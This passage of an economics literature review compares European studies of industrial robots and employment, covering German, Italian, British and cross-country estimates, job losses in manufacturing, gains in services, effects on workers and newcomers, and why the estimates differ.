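Unlike the employment rates, the percentages in the first row do not add up to the total, because manufacturing and the other sectors differ in size. The employment rates are small partly because they are calculated over the whole population, and only about 28 of every 100 inhabitants held a job of the kind counted here.

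Dauth and colleagues counted jobs outside manufacturing directly, rather than inferring the gain from an unchanged total. Most of the gain was in services to other businesses, such as cleaning, security and information technology. Some of these jobs may not have been new, because if a car plant outsources its cleaning, the same cleaners move from manufacturing to services in the statistics. Dauth and colleagues think automation may have encouraged such outsourcing.

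The best estimate is that services fully made up for the factory losses, but the margin of error is wide. With the standard errors that Adão and colleagues proposed for shift-share studies, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain elsewhere is quite significant at the 10 percent level. For total employment, these standard errors give a range from about 1.9 jobs lost per robot to 2.5 gained. Grouping the districts by larger region gives a range from 4.0 lost to 4.6 gained, which would include the loss of about three jobs per robot in the six-country study.

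Robots explain only part of the decline in German manufacturing jobs. At the average exposure, the estimate implies a loss of 2.2 percent of these jobs. The average district lost 9.7 percent, so robots would account for just over a fifth of the decline. Large districts lost more, so weighting districts by employment raises the average loss to 16.9 percent and lowers the share due to robots to about 13 percent.

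The German findings changed little between versions of the study. The first version, *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017), used an older industry classification that matched the robot data less well. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Suedekum and Woessner, 2018) also found job losses in manufacturing and gains in business services, with no effect on total employment.

In western Germany, the districts that later gained more robots added jobs faster than others between 1984 and 1994, though the difference is uncertain. Controlling for this earlier growth leaves the manufacturing loss at about 0.46 percent but reduces the gain in other sectors from 0.68 to 0.54 percent. A small part of the apparent gain may therefore reflect growth that began before the robots arrived.

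In *Robots and employment*, Dottori (2020) compared 784 Italian local labour markets (groups of municipalities linked by commuting) from 1991 to 2016. Exposure rose by an average of 2.3 robots per thousand workers. Dottori's main estimates are that each additional robot per thousand workers changed total employment by +0.02 percent, manufacturing employment by −2.2 percent and employment in other sectors by +0.2 percent. None of these estimates is statistically significant.

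Without controls for trade and computers, the manufacturing estimate is −2.5 percent and significant at the 10 percent level. The controls cover trade with China and eastern Europe and investment in computers over the same years as robot adoption, so they do not remove trends from before 1991. Adding them reduces the estimated loss only slightly but makes it less precise. When larger labour markets are given more weight, the estimate with all the controls is again −2.2 percent and just significant at the 10 percent level. Dottori calculates that robots would explain about a sixth of the fall in Italian manufacturing employment if the estimate were taken at face value.

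Italy, like Germany, had no clear loss of total employment, but there is no sign that services made up for lost factory jobs. Dottori also counted jobs outside manufacturing directly, and the estimated effects range from slightly positive to slightly negative, depending on the weighting and the controls. They also depend on the instrument. With Spanish robot figures alone, employment in other sectors rises by a statistically significant 2.5 percent, while with Danish figures it falls by an insignificant 0.3 percent.

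Even the sign of the manufacturing effect depends on how Dottori measures employment. The estimate is +0.2 percentage points, also not significant, when the outcome is manufacturing jobs as a share of the working-age population. One possible reason for the difference is that a measure of percentage changes counts a 10 percent fall in factory jobs equally in an industrial town and in a farming area with two small workshops, although the town loses far more jobs.

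A single plant can also strongly influence a small labour market. The four Italian labour markets with the highest exposure to robots, including Termini Imerese in Sicily and Cassino in Lazio, all had important car plants. The Termini Imerese plant closed in 2011, but exposure is calculated from 1991 employment shares and robots added nationally up to 2016. The town therefore still ranks as the most exposed in Italy, and the closure can look like an effect of robots.

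### The years closest to 1995 to 2005

Both studies also report results for shorter periods. The table gives the percentage change in jobs for each additional robot per thousand workers:

| Country and period | Manufacturing | Other sectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1994–2007 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Germany, 1994–2014 | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Italy, 1991–2001 | −3.5 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Italy, 1991–2011 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
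| Italy, 1991–2016 | −2.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

In Germany, the manufacturing loss up to 2007 is small and not statistically significant. Most of the loss may have come after 2007, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out an equal effect in both periods. The gain in other sectors is visible by 2007, though it is significant with only one of the two types of standard error.

This makes it harder to explain why Chen and Frey found a small loss of jobs outside German manufacturing over almost the same years. They suggested that robots may have created more jobs after the financial crisis, but Dauth and colleagues estimated a gain before the crisis.

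The Italian results for 1991 to 2001 are much worse. The losses in manufacturing and in total employment are both highly statistically significant. Manufacturing employment as a share of the working-age population fell by 0.43 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers. Employment in other sectors rose by 0.10 points, which is not significant and would have offset less than a quarter of the manufacturing loss.

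Dottori's estimates for the 1990s are closer than those for the full period to the Italian losses that Chen and Frey report. Chen and Frey's 2021 estimate is a fall of 0.42 points in jobs per inhabitant, or roughly 0.6 points in jobs per person of working age. That is within the margin of error of Dottori's estimate for the 1990s (−0.33 points) but outside the margin for 1991 to 2016 (+0.12 points). At least part of the disagreement about Italy could therefore come from the choice of years.

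Dottori urges caution about the results for the 1990s because the robot data cover only 1993 to 2001, which may be too short a period to show a long-term effect. The employment figures start two years earlier and so include all of Italy's recession of 1992 and 1993. If that recession hit industrial areas hardest, some of its job losses would appear as an effect of robots. The estimate is also large enough to suggest this, since a 1.6 percent fall in total employment means 16 jobs lost per robot. Without instruments, the estimate is about half as large and not statistically significant.

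If the losses were real, either they did not last or later robots did less harm. Dottori points out that the number of robots grew fastest in these early years and suggests that the effect of robots may depend on how quickly they spread. A local economy may be able to absorb 50 displaced workers a year more easily than 500 at once.

### Workers already in the factories

Both studies followed people who already had factory jobs and compared industries that added many robots with industries that added few. The German sample has 720,562 workers aged 22 to 44 in 1994, and the Italian sample has 157,308 aged 22 to 41 in 1993. All had worked for their employer for at least two years. The researchers added up the days each person worked over the next 20 years in Germany and 23 years in Italy.

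The next table shows the change in days worked over the whole period for each additional robot per thousand workers in the person's original industry:

| Place of work | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Original employer | +8.4 | +20.7 |
| Other manufacturing employers | −4.4 | −6.7 |
| Outside manufacturing | −2.5 | −4.1 |
| All employers | +1.5 | +9.9 |

The gains at the original employer are highly significant in both countries. In Germany, over 20 years, a worker whose industry was at the 75th percentile of robot growth (26 more robots per thousand workers) spent 171 more days at the original plant than one at the 25th percentile (5.5 more), or between eight and nine more days a year. The same comparison in Italy gives about eight working days a year. The German worker's total employment was only about 30 days higher over the 20 years, which is not a significant difference.

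People who left their original employer worked less in other factories, especially in their original industry in Italy, and did not make up for it with more work in services. The average therefore combines longer employment for those who stayed with losses for many who left.

To check whether jobs in these industries had always been more secure, Dauth and colleagues repeated the calculation for people who were factory workers in 1978, following them until 1994, before most of the robots arrived. Workers in the industries that would later add robots did not stay longer with their employer, so the longer stay at the original plant after 1994 seems to be new. They did work slightly more days in total, so the small gain in total days worked after 1994 probably has little to do with robots.

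Many German workers who stayed at their original plant changed jobs within it. In the district-level estimates, about 75 percent of the additional employment at the original plant was in a different occupation, while the individual estimates put the share closer to 60 percent. The new occupations involved less routine work and more abstract tasks, and they typically paid better. At the average district exposure, the typical pay of stayers' occupations rose by only about 0.3 percent more than it would have without robots.

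The Italian records don't show such changes because they distinguish only manual workers, office workers, managers and apprentices. A welder who becomes a maintenance mechanic is still recorded as a manual worker. Among people who began in manual jobs, robots were associated with less time in office or managerial work. Dottori concludes that moving from manual jobs into such work may have been difficult.

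Firms may have kept their workers because dismissing them was expensive or because their experience was useful. Dauth and colleagues looked for evidence by comparing areas of Germany with high and low union membership. In the more unionized areas, the gain in employment at the original plant was twice as large, and the total loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large (0.26 against 0.75 percent). They take this as a sign that strong worker protection reduced displacement. But the difference in job losses is well within the margin of error, and the more unionized areas may have differed in other ways.

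Dottori suggests that workers' knowledge of their firm complemented the robots, so both employer and worker had reason to continue the job. Firms may also have kept their better workers and let others go. The Italian data contain no information on education, so they cannot be used to rule this out. Studies of individual firms support another possibility, that firms with robots grew while competitors without them shrank. The exposure figures cover whole industries, so they do not show whether the workers who stayed longer were in the firms that bought the robots.

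### Fewer openings for newcomers

Dauth and colleagues divided the German manufacturing loss of 0.47 percent according to where the workers of 2014 had been in 1994:

| Situation in 1994 | Contribution to the change in manufacturing jobs, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Working in the same plant | +0.17 |
| Working in another manufacturing plant | −0.25 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 |
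| Working in another sector in the same region | −0.05 |
| Working in another region | 0.00 |
| Without a job | −0.09 |

Together, the people who worked in factories in 1994 account for a loss of only 0.08 points. More than half of the total loss comes from people who started work after 1994 and were less likely to be in manufacturing by 2014. Newcomers would account for much of any change over 20 years, since anyone older than 45 in 1994 was over 65 by 2014. Even so, robots mostly reduced the number of factory jobs open to the next generation, and the pattern does not suggest mass dismissals.

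Many of these newcomers found work in other sectors, where people who had entered the labour market since 1994 also account for most of the gain (0.57 of the 0.72 percent). They had never worked in a factory, so they did not switch jobs from manufacturing to services. A school-leaver who would have become an apprentice at a car plant might instead have joined a software or security firm.

In German districts exposed to robots, workers under about 30 also became more educated. For each additional robot per thousand workers, the share with a university degree rose by 0.11 percentage points and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09 points. Dauth and colleagues conclude that young people changed their educational choices because of robots. But the figures cover people who work in a district, so graduates moving there for engineering jobs could also explain the change.

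Dottori found a similar change in Italy among people starting work with no recorded job in the previous three years. In the average labour market, the share of these entrants who went into manufacturing fell from 24.1 percent in 1993 to 16.2 percent in 2016. The fall was larger in industries and places with more robots, and Dottori estimates that robots explain about a fifth of it. The result is similar for people returning to work after a shorter break.

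These Italian figures are shares of all entrants, so they show which industries newcomers joined but not how many found work. If factories hired fewer young people, manufacturing's share would fall whether or not those people found jobs elsewhere. Dottori's separate estimates for other sectors show no clear gain, so it is uncertain whether young Italians found as many jobs outside manufacturing as young Germans did.

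### Wages and earnings

In German districts, each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the average manufacturing wage by 0.11 percent and raised the average wage in other sectors by 0.09 percent. At the average exposure, this means a loss of about half a percent in manufacturing wages over 20 years. The manufacturing loss is not statistically significant, and the gain in other sectors is significant only with the standard errors that group districts by region. Average wages can also rise without anyone earning more, if the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs.

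Following the same people over time avoids this problem. Over 20 years, a German worker at the 75th percentile of exposure to robot growth earned about 3,400 euros less in total than one at the 25th percentile. That gap is only 8.7 percent of one year's pay and could be due to chance. Earnings from the original employer rose, but earnings from other employers fell by slightly more.

Occupation made a larger difference. In the same comparison, machine operators lost about 41 percent of a year's pay over the 20 years, and workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Engineers, scientists and managers seem to have gained, but their estimates are not statistically significant. Workers without a degree lost some earnings on average, with or without a completed apprenticeship, and graduates gained, but the margins of error for these groups are wide.

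In Italy, earnings rose slightly because people worked more days, while their average daily wage did not change significantly. Those who stayed with their original firm received a small wage increase, worth about 53 euros a year in the comparison between the 75th and 25th percentiles. Office workers and managers had larger wage gains than manual workers, so robots may have widened pay differences within Italian industry even though they did not shorten manual workers' careers.

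### Conflicting results for Britain

Kariel (2021), in *Job Creators or Job Killers?*, estimates that robots increased employment in Britain. Robots directly replaced workers in car manufacturing but had positive effects in services. Kariel reports the services result separately rather than inferring it from the total. There is also some evidence that robots raised part-time pay. The overall employment estimate contradicts Chen and Frey, who found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the British employment rate by 0.94 percentage points between 1991 and 2007.

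One difference between the studies is the instrument they use to deal with the problem that firms choose when to buy robots. Chen and Frey predict British exposure from robot adoption in other European countries, while Kariel uses a new instrument. Either instrument could be biased, which matters especially in Britain because it had so few robots. Chen and Frey revised their British estimate considerably between versions, but it was always negative, so the revisions do not explain Kariel's positive result.

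Prashar's master's thesis, *Evaluating the impact of automation on labour markets in England and Wales*, also found losses, using data on local authorities. According to Prashar's seminar abstract, robots significantly reduced employment through their use in the manufacture of transport equipment, and there was no sign that gains elsewhere made up for the loss. The thesis is not fully independent of Chen and Frey's work, because Frey was one of its two supervisors.

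For the years around 1995 to 2005, the British evidence therefore comes mainly from Chen and Frey, who found a loss in total employment but no significant effect on jobs outside manufacturing, which they measured directly. Prashar's conclusion about offsetting gains concerns total employment, which can fall even while services are growing. Kariel and Prashar both link job losses to robots in vehicle manufacturing, so they disagree mainly about how many jobs robots created in the rest of the economy.

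## Which manufacturing branches lost jobs, and which services gained them?

Jestl gives the most detailed breakdown, comparing 270 NUTS 2 regions in 23 countries between 2001 and 2016. Regions that added more robots lost jobs mainly in electronics and electrical equipment, in vehicles, and in chemicals, plastics and mineral products. They gained jobs in trade, transport and hospitality and in professional and support services. The estimated gains and losses were about equal, so robots had no measurable effect on total employment.

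### Building the regional figures

Europe has no single source that counts workers by region and detailed industry over a long period. Eurostat's business statistics come closest, but they have many gaps for services and leave out farming, public administration, education and health. Jestl filled the gaps with estimates and then adjusted the figures to fit national accounts, which give each industry's employment for the whole country, and regional accounts, which give each region's employment in six broad sectors.

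Suppose the business statistics show 18,000 car workers across a country's regions, but the national accounts show 20,000. First, every region's figure is raised by a ninth. Some regions then have more workers than the regional accounts show, so each region's figures are rescaled to match, which leaves the industry totals slightly off again. Repeating the two steps brings the figures closer to both sets of totals.

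This makes the figures consistent but cannot recover missing detail. The service figures are less certain than the factory figures because more of them are estimates. For 15 of the 23 countries, the robot data have no breakdown by industry before 2004, so Jestl applied the 2004 breakdown to 2001.

### Losses and gains of similar size

The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, with controls for trade with China and for investment in computers, telecommunications and software. The employment rate is a share of people aged 15 to 64. The symbols † and ‡ mark significance at the 10 and 5 percent levels.

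| Jobs counted | Country supplying the instrument | Number of jobs, in percent | Employment rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | United States | −0.77 † | −0.127 ‡ |
| Other sectors | United States | +0.32 † | +0.128 |
| Total | United States | +0.08 | +0.001 |
| Other sectors | South Korea | +0.94 ‡ | +0.306 † |

If 65 percent of working-age people have a job, a fall of 0.127 percentage points means about two manufacturing jobs lost per robot. Dauth and colleagues found a similar loss in Germany, 1.7 jobs per robot. Leaving out the German regions does not change Jestl's results.

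The evidence for gains outside manufacturing depends on the employment measure and the instrument. With American robot figures as the instrument, the estimated rise in the number of jobs is significant at the 10 percent level, but the rise in the employment rate is not. Both estimates are significant and more than twice as large with South Korean figures. The two instruments predict robot exposure about equally well, so there is no statistical reason to prefer one of them.

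The choice of instrument affects the conclusion. The American figures suggest that job gains in other sectors just offset the factory losses, while the Korean figures suggest that the gains exceeded the losses, provided the manufacturing loss is the same with both instruments. Jestl writes that the two instruments give similar results but prints the Korean estimates only for jobs outside manufacturing.

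Migration is one reason the number of jobs and the employment rate can change by different amounts. If service jobs and the working-age population both grow by 3 percent, the region has more service jobs but the same service employment rate.

The estimate of 0.001 for total employment is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 0.19 points in either direction, or roughly three jobs lost or gained per robot. This range includes the six-country study's estimate of −0.15 points for people aged 15 to 64.

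When Jestl also controlled for the growth of each region's output, the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs became larger. This could mean that robots raised output and so saved some factory jobs. But a region's output also depends on how many people work there, so the control may remove part of the change in employment that the regression is meant to explain.

### Losses by manufacturing branch

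The next table gives the same estimates for nine branches, using the American instrument:

| Branch | Number of jobs, in percent | Employment rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics and electrical equipment | −4.8 ‡ | −0.053 ‡ |
| Vehicles and other transport equipment | −6.0 ‡ | −0.025 |
| Chemicals, plastics and mineral products | −1.4 † | −0.020 † |
| Metals and metal products | −0.8 | −0.020 † |
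| Food, drink and tobacco | −0.8 | −0.011 |
| Wood, paper and printing | 0.0 | −0.006 |
| Machinery | +0.2 | −0.002 |
| Furniture and other manufacturing | −0.1 | 0.000 |
| Textiles, clothing and leather | −1.3 | +0.009 |

The figures in the last column add up to the total manufacturing loss of 0.127 points. Electronics and electrical equipment account for about 40 percent of that loss, and vehicles for about a fifth.

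Vehicle makers had the largest percentage loss of jobs, but their loss measured by the employment rate is not statistically significant. As in the Italian estimates, the percentage measure gives small and large local industries equal weight, while the employment rate gives more weight to places where the industry is a large employer. The weaker result for the employment rate suggests that the big car-making regions did not consistently lose vehicle jobs as they added robots.

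These estimates relate jobs in one branch to all the robots in the region, many of which were in car plants. Electronics may therefore have lost jobs for reasons other than robots in electronics factories. Some jobs may have gone because firms moved production abroad. Jestl controls for trade with China but not for production that moved elsewhere, for example to eastern Europe. Chen and Frey separated robots in the car industry from other robots but looked at total employment.

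With nine branches tested, the results for chemicals and metals could be due to chance. They are less convincing than the loss in electronics, which is significant at the 1 percent level on both measures.

### Gains by service group

The gains are limited to two of the four service groups that Jestl reports:

| Service group | Number of jobs, in percent | Employment rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
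| Professional and support services | +1.10 ‡ | +0.103 ‡ |
| Trade, transport and hospitality | +0.63 ‡ | +0.102 † |
| Finance and real estate | +0.30 | +0.010 |
| Public administration, education, health, arts and other services | +0.02 | −0.008 |

The job gain in trade, transport and hospitality contrasts with the result of the six-country study, where the only significant effect on a single sector was a job loss in wholesale and retail trade.

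Together, the four groups gained 0.21 percentage points, but the estimate for all jobs outside manufacturing is only 0.13. The remaining sectors (farming, mining, utilities, construction, and information and communication) must therefore have lost about 0.08 points combined. Jestl does not report them separately, so it is unclear which of them lost jobs or whether the loss is more than chance. On these estimates, the service gains were larger than the factory losses, and part of those gains offset losses in other sectors.

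### How factory robots could create service jobs

These services used hardly any robots, so any effect must have come from changes in the factories. It may have spread through suppliers and customers. For example, a car plant that cuts its costs and sells more cars needs more lorry drivers, and its dealers need more sales staff. The plant may also hire outside engineers to install and program the robots. This would fit the gains in transport, trade and professional services.

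Another route is extra spending, part of the productivity effect, which would benefit restaurants and shops. The data group restaurants, shops and haulage firms together, so this route cannot be separated from the first. Public services may show no gain because they depend more on government budgets than on local sales.

Service firms may also find it easier to recruit when factories hire fewer people, as the German evidence on newcomers to the labour market suggests. Petit, Jaccoud and Ciarli (2023), in *Heterogeneous Adjustments of Labor Markets to Automation Technologies*, studied 227 regions in 22 countries from 1995 to 2017 and concluded that low-paid workers moving between sectors accounted for much of the adjustment to automation, which included computers, telecommunications and software as well as robots.

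Some of the gain may reflect only outsourcing, as in Germany, because support services include cleaning firms and temporary employment agencies. The service groups are too broad to show how often this happened.

### Robots and software

For each additional 1,000 euros of software and databases per worker, the employment rate fell by 0.041 points in manufacturing and 0.154 points in other sectors. The total fall of 0.195 points is highly statistically significant. Within manufacturing, the number of jobs fell significantly in textiles, wood and paper, chemicals, electronics and machinery, but not in vehicles.

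The software results are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the robot results. American and Japanese investment did not predict European software investment well enough to serve as an instrument, so the software figures are ordinary least squares estimates. Those for manufacturing and for other sectors are also no longer significant when larger regions get more weight. In the 2024 journal version, Jestl calls the link between software and employment an association, although the working paper had called it an impact.

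The total number of jobs did not fall in regions that invested more in software. Their employment rate may have fallen partly because their population grew. A city with many software firms can attract newcomers faster than it adds jobs, which lowers its employment rate even if software replaces no workers.

Jestl's estimates also cast doubt on the large benefit from computers in the six-country study, where an extra 1,000 euros of computer and telecommunications equipment per worker was associated with a 2.3-point rise in the employment rate. Jestl finds that computer hardware and telecommunications equipment have small negative effects on the total employment rate, and neither is significant. Computer hardware is associated with more manufacturing jobs, but only when the outcome is the number of jobs.

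### Evidence on robots installed before 2005

Jestl's study period overlaps with the decade from 1995 to 2005 by only four years. Jestl also estimated the effects separately for 2001 to 2008 and 2008 to 2016 and found no evidence that they differed, whereas Antón and colleagues found that the effect changed sign after 2005. Jestl's study does not print these separate estimates, and neither period isolates the years before 2005.

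Ciarli and colleagues provide more evidence on early robots, though only in manufacturing. Their main finding was a small early gain in employment within the same industry and region, followed by a loss after 13 years. Because the data run from 1996 to 2017, the 13-year estimate can only relate robots in place between 1996 and 2004 to employment between 2009 and 2017. It therefore also includes any effects of the financial crisis on the same industries.

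Ciarli and colleagues divided the industries into two groups by how much automation technology each industry used in 1996. The high-technology group consists of vehicles; electronics and electrical equipment; and chemicals, plastics and minerals. These are the same three branches in which Jestl found significant job losses. Ciarli and colleagues found that the jobs lost in this group did not return in later years. The agreement between the two studies is useful because they use different employment data, although both rely on the same robot counts.

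The pattern also varied by type of region. In capital cities and other service centres, such as London, Paris and Hamburg, more robots were associated with lower manufacturing employment from the start. In traditional manufacturing regions, they were associated with higher employment at first and lower employment later. In less industrial regions, including most of Spain, southern Italy and eastern Germany, 10 percent more robots were associated with about 2 percent more employment for up to six years. The mix of industries does not explain these differences. These are again only associations, and growing factories may explain the gains in less industrial regions.

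The same research group later looked at total employment. In *Automation and Employment over the Technology Life Cycle*, Jaccoud, Petit and colleagues (2024) divided 1995 to 2017 into periods according to how quickly European robot use was growing. The table shows their instrumented estimates for 163 regions in 12 western European countries. Each figure is the yearly change associated with exposure one standard deviation higher. The employed share is the number of workers aged 15 to 64 divided by the whole population.

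| Period | Number of jobs, in percent per year | Employed share, in percentage points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2002 | +0.13 | +0.19 ‡ |
| 2002–2006 | −0.56 ‡ | −0.14 ‡ |
| 2006–2013 | +0.55 ‡ | +0.36 ‡ |
| 2013–2017 | +0.09 | −0.05 † |

Multiplying each yearly figure by the length of its period gives a loss of about 1.3 percent of jobs between 1995 and 2006, but a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the employed share. These totals are rough because a standard deviation of exposure represents a different number of robots in each period. Jaccoud and colleagues write that the first two periods together show a negative effect, in line with the losses that Antón and colleagues found for 1995 to 2005, but this is true only of the number of jobs.

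The method also cannot distinguish a car-making region from a textile region, because it uses only six broad sectors and almost all robots are in one of them, which combines manufacturing, mining and utilities. Within a country, a region's exposure depends mostly on this sector's share of the region's employment in 1980. The regressions do not control separately for the size of manufacturing, so anything else that happened to industrial regions in those years can look like an effect of robots.

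### Comparisons of industries across countries

Two studies from 2026 compare industries in different countries and contain no regional data, so they miss any jobs that robots created or destroyed in other industries nearby.

In *Robots, ICT and employment* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026), Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues studied 301 country-industry pairs and found no significant link, on average, between robots and employment from 1995 to 2020. They describe their sample as 20 European Union countries, but their charts include Norway and leave out Germany and Spain.

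The link between robots and employment growth depended on how many robots an industry already had and how much it invested in information and communication technology (ICT). Among industries that had robots in 1995, a one-standard-deviation larger increase in robots was associated with annual employment growth 0.8 percentage points higher where ICT investment was low and 0.4 points lower where it was high. In industries without robots in 1995, the link was positive at both levels of ICT investment. These figures describe unusually large increases, since one standard deviation across the whole sample is about 7 robots per 100 employees and nine in ten industries added fewer than 4.

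Bosone and colleagues suggest that firms new to robots need extra staff to introduce them, while experienced firms can replace workers more readily. But many industries listed as having no robots in 1995 may just lack data. In the study's chart, the countries with robots that year appear to be Italy, France, Sweden, Finland and Norway, the only ones in the sample with a full breakdown by industry since 1993. Countries such as Austria and Belgium had only national totals, so their industries could appear to have no robots even if they used them.

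The study provides little evidence about employment before 2005 because it measures only the overall change from 1995 to 2020. A check starting in 2000 gave similar results but also ended in 2020. The study's evidence on services that gained jobs is also limited, since the only services in its sample are scientific research and health and social care.

*Automation and Jobs* (Mammadov, 2026), a working paper from the Prague University of Economics and Business, covers 32 countries and 18 industries from 1994 to 2019. It treats manufacturing as one industry, so it cannot show which branches lost jobs. A 1 percent rise in robots per worker was associated with a fall of about 0.2 percent in an industry's employment.

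Part of this link is automatic. If an industry has 100 robots and its workforce falls from 10,000 to 9,900, the number of robots per worker rises by 1 percent even if nobody buys a robot. The regression then links a fall in employment to a rise in robot use. The same problem affects the analysis by Bosone and colleagues, but they reached similar conclusions when they repeated it with the number of robots instead of robots per worker.

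Mammadov also compares western Europe with central and eastern Europe. The paper's conclusion links automation more closely to pressure on jobs in the east, but the estimated fall in employment is slightly smaller there. A 1 percent rise in robots per worker went with a fall in employment of 0.20 percent in central and eastern Europe and 0.23 percent in the other countries. The robot data for many of the eastern countries begin only in 2004, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about the east before 2005.

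The paper's table of sector results shows a large positive figure for professional services, which probably means that they grew quickly compared with other industries, whether or not robots contributed. The table has the same constant, number of observations and statistical fit as the paper's main employment regression, so its figures are probably average differences in growth between industries.

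## Why do the European estimates differ?

Estimates of the effect on total employment range from a gain of about two jobs per robot to a loss of more than 60. They differ partly because researchers choose different years, countries and instruments, and calculate robot exposure in different ways. The size of the regions seems to matter less. Chance also accounts for a large part of the range, since many of the margins of error overlap.

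Studies of industries and firms report job gains more often than regional studies do. The studies measure employment at different levels, and a firm or an industry can gain jobs while its region loses them.

### The estimates on one scale

The table shows the main estimates for total employment on a common scale. The last column shows each estimate multiplied by the average rise in exposure, in robots per thousand workers. The job figures for Chen and Frey are based on the assumption that half the population has a job.

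| Study | Area and years | Population | Points of the employment rate per robot per thousand workers | Jobs per robot | Average rise in exposure | Implied change in the employment rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiacchio and colleagues | Six countries, 1995–2007 | Over 15 | −0.16 to −0.20 | −3 to −4 | 3.25 | −0.5 to −0.7 |
| Antón and colleagues | 16 countries, 1995–2005 | Working age | −0.7 to −0.8 | −12 to −14 | 0.4 to 1.3 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
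| Chen and Frey | Norway, to 2007 | Everyone | −3.22 | −64 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Chen and Frey | United Kingdom, to 2007 | Everyone | −0.94 | −19 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Chen and Frey | Italy, to 2007 | Everyone | −0.42 | −8 | 2.2 | −0.9 |
| Chen and Frey | Germany, to 2007 | Everyone | −0.08 | −2 | about 2.5 | −0.2 |
| Chen and Frey | Spain, to 2007 | Everyone | +0.03 | +1 | 2.2 | +0.1 |
| Dauth and colleagues | Germany, 1994–2014 | Everyone | +0.01 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
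| Dottori | Italy, 1991–2016 | Working age | +0.12 | +2 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| Jestl | 23 countries, 2001–2016 | 15 to 64 | 0.00 | 0 | not stated | 0.0 |

The estimates differ much less in the overall change in employment they imply than in their effects per robot. Norway's estimated job loss per robot is eight times Italy's, but exposure to robots rose far less in Norway, so both estimates imply a fall of about one percentage point. The largest effects per robot come from places where exposure rose little, so comparing effects per robot exaggerates the disagreement.

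Antón and colleagues estimated a loss per robot about four times as large as the six-country study did, but average exposure in their data rose by only 0.4, which implies a fall of about 0.3 points in the employment rate. That average is too low, because it compares 129 regions in 1995 with 187 in 2005, and many of the added regions were in eastern Europe and had few robots. It also gives small and large regions equal weight, although the regressions give more weight to large ones. In the 12 European Union countries with the most robots, exposure rose by 1.3, which implies a fall of 0.9 to 1.0 points.

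The exposure figures in the six-country study are probably too high. Its table of averages implies 4.8 robots per thousand workers in the average region in 2007, although its text gives 4.2. Both are hard to reconcile with the study's national figures of about 4.5 for Germany and half that for France. A likely reason is that Chiacchio and colleagues took regional employment from business statistics, which leave out farming, public administration, education and health. If these sectors employed 40 percent of workers and the study did not add them back, exposure would be two thirds too high. The effect of one more robot per thousand workers would then be −0.27 points instead of −0.16, or about 5.5 jobs lost per robot instead of 3.3. The implied fall over the whole period would still be 0.5 points, because the larger effect per robot would offset the lower exposure.

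Units and outcome measures can also make the estimates misleading to compare. The tables by Antón and colleagues use the label "robots per worker", but their formula counts workers in thousands. Taken literally, the label would mean one job lost for every 83 robots. Dottori's result for Italy is a gain of about two jobs per robot when the outcome is the employment rate, but only 0.2 when it is the percentage change in jobs.

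Many of these differences are within the margin of error. The more precise of the two estimates by Antón and colleagues is −0.8 points, with a range from about −1.6 to zero that includes the six-country estimate.

### Changing one thing at a time

The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause of a disagreement. The table therefore shows how a study's estimate changed when its researchers altered one feature of the calculation. The figures are in percentage points of the employment rate.

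| What changed | Study and jobs counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decade, from 1995–2005 to 2005–2015 | Antón and colleagues, broad industry | −0.7 | +1.7 |
| Separate trends for groups of countries added | Antón and colleagues, broad industry, no instrument | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Last year, from 2001 to 2016 | Dottori, all jobs in Italy | −0.33 | +0.12 |
| South Korean instrument added | Antón and colleagues, all jobs | −0.3 | −0.7 |
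| Instruments added | Chiacchio and colleagues, all jobs | −0.26 | −0.16 |
| Separate constant for each country | Chiacchio and colleagues, all jobs | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Danish robots removed from the instrument | Chiacchio and colleagues, all jobs | −0.16 | −0.24 |
| Ages 15 to 64 instead of everyone over 15 | Chiacchio and colleagues, all jobs | −0.16 | −0.15 |

The choice of years makes the largest difference. The first comparison also adds countries, but the relationship becomes positive after 2005 even in the six countries that Chiacchio and colleagues studied. However, the German estimates for total employment barely change when the period ends in 2014 instead of 2007, and Jestl found no difference between the years before and after 2008.

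Estimates differ between countries even when the years and the method are nearly the same. In Chen and Frey's study, exposure rose by 2.2 in both Italy and Spain, but the estimated effect on total employment was −0.42 points in Italy and close to zero in Spain. A pooled estimate therefore depends on which countries have data. When Antón and colleagues controlled for imports and computers in the second decade, missing data cut their sample from 187 regions to 82, and the estimate for all jobs changed from +0.1 to −0.9. Neither estimate is statistically significant, and the new controls may have caused part of the change.

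Region size does not seem to explain the differences well. In theory, small regions should show larger losses because more of the gains spread beyond their borders, but Jestl's large regions and the small German districts both lost about two manufacturing jobs per robot. Chen and Frey found a small loss of total employment in Germany and Dauth and colleagues found none, although both studies divided the country into the same 402 districts. Nobody has estimated the effect for small and large regions from the same data.

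The definition of industry probably matters little for the instrumented estimates, since Antón and colleagues report similar results for manufacturing alone. It may matter more for simple correlations. In the countries with data for all 20 years, they found almost no correlation between robots and manufacturing employment in the first decade. In the six countries of the earlier study, the correlation was −0.17, apparently for industry broadly defined.

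Allowing for differences between countries reduces the estimated employment loss in the six-country study, but turns a small gain into a small loss in the uninstrumented estimates by Antón and colleagues. Antón and colleagues note that controlling for separate trends in each country can absorb part of an effect that develops slowly, so these controls do not always improve the estimate.

The South Korean instrument more than doubles the estimated job loss, while the instrument that combines British and Danish figures with dismissal laws reduces it. If the only problem were that thriving regions bought more robots, both should have increased the estimated loss. At least one of them may therefore capture something other than robots, although the difference could also be due to chance.

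### Errors in the robot data

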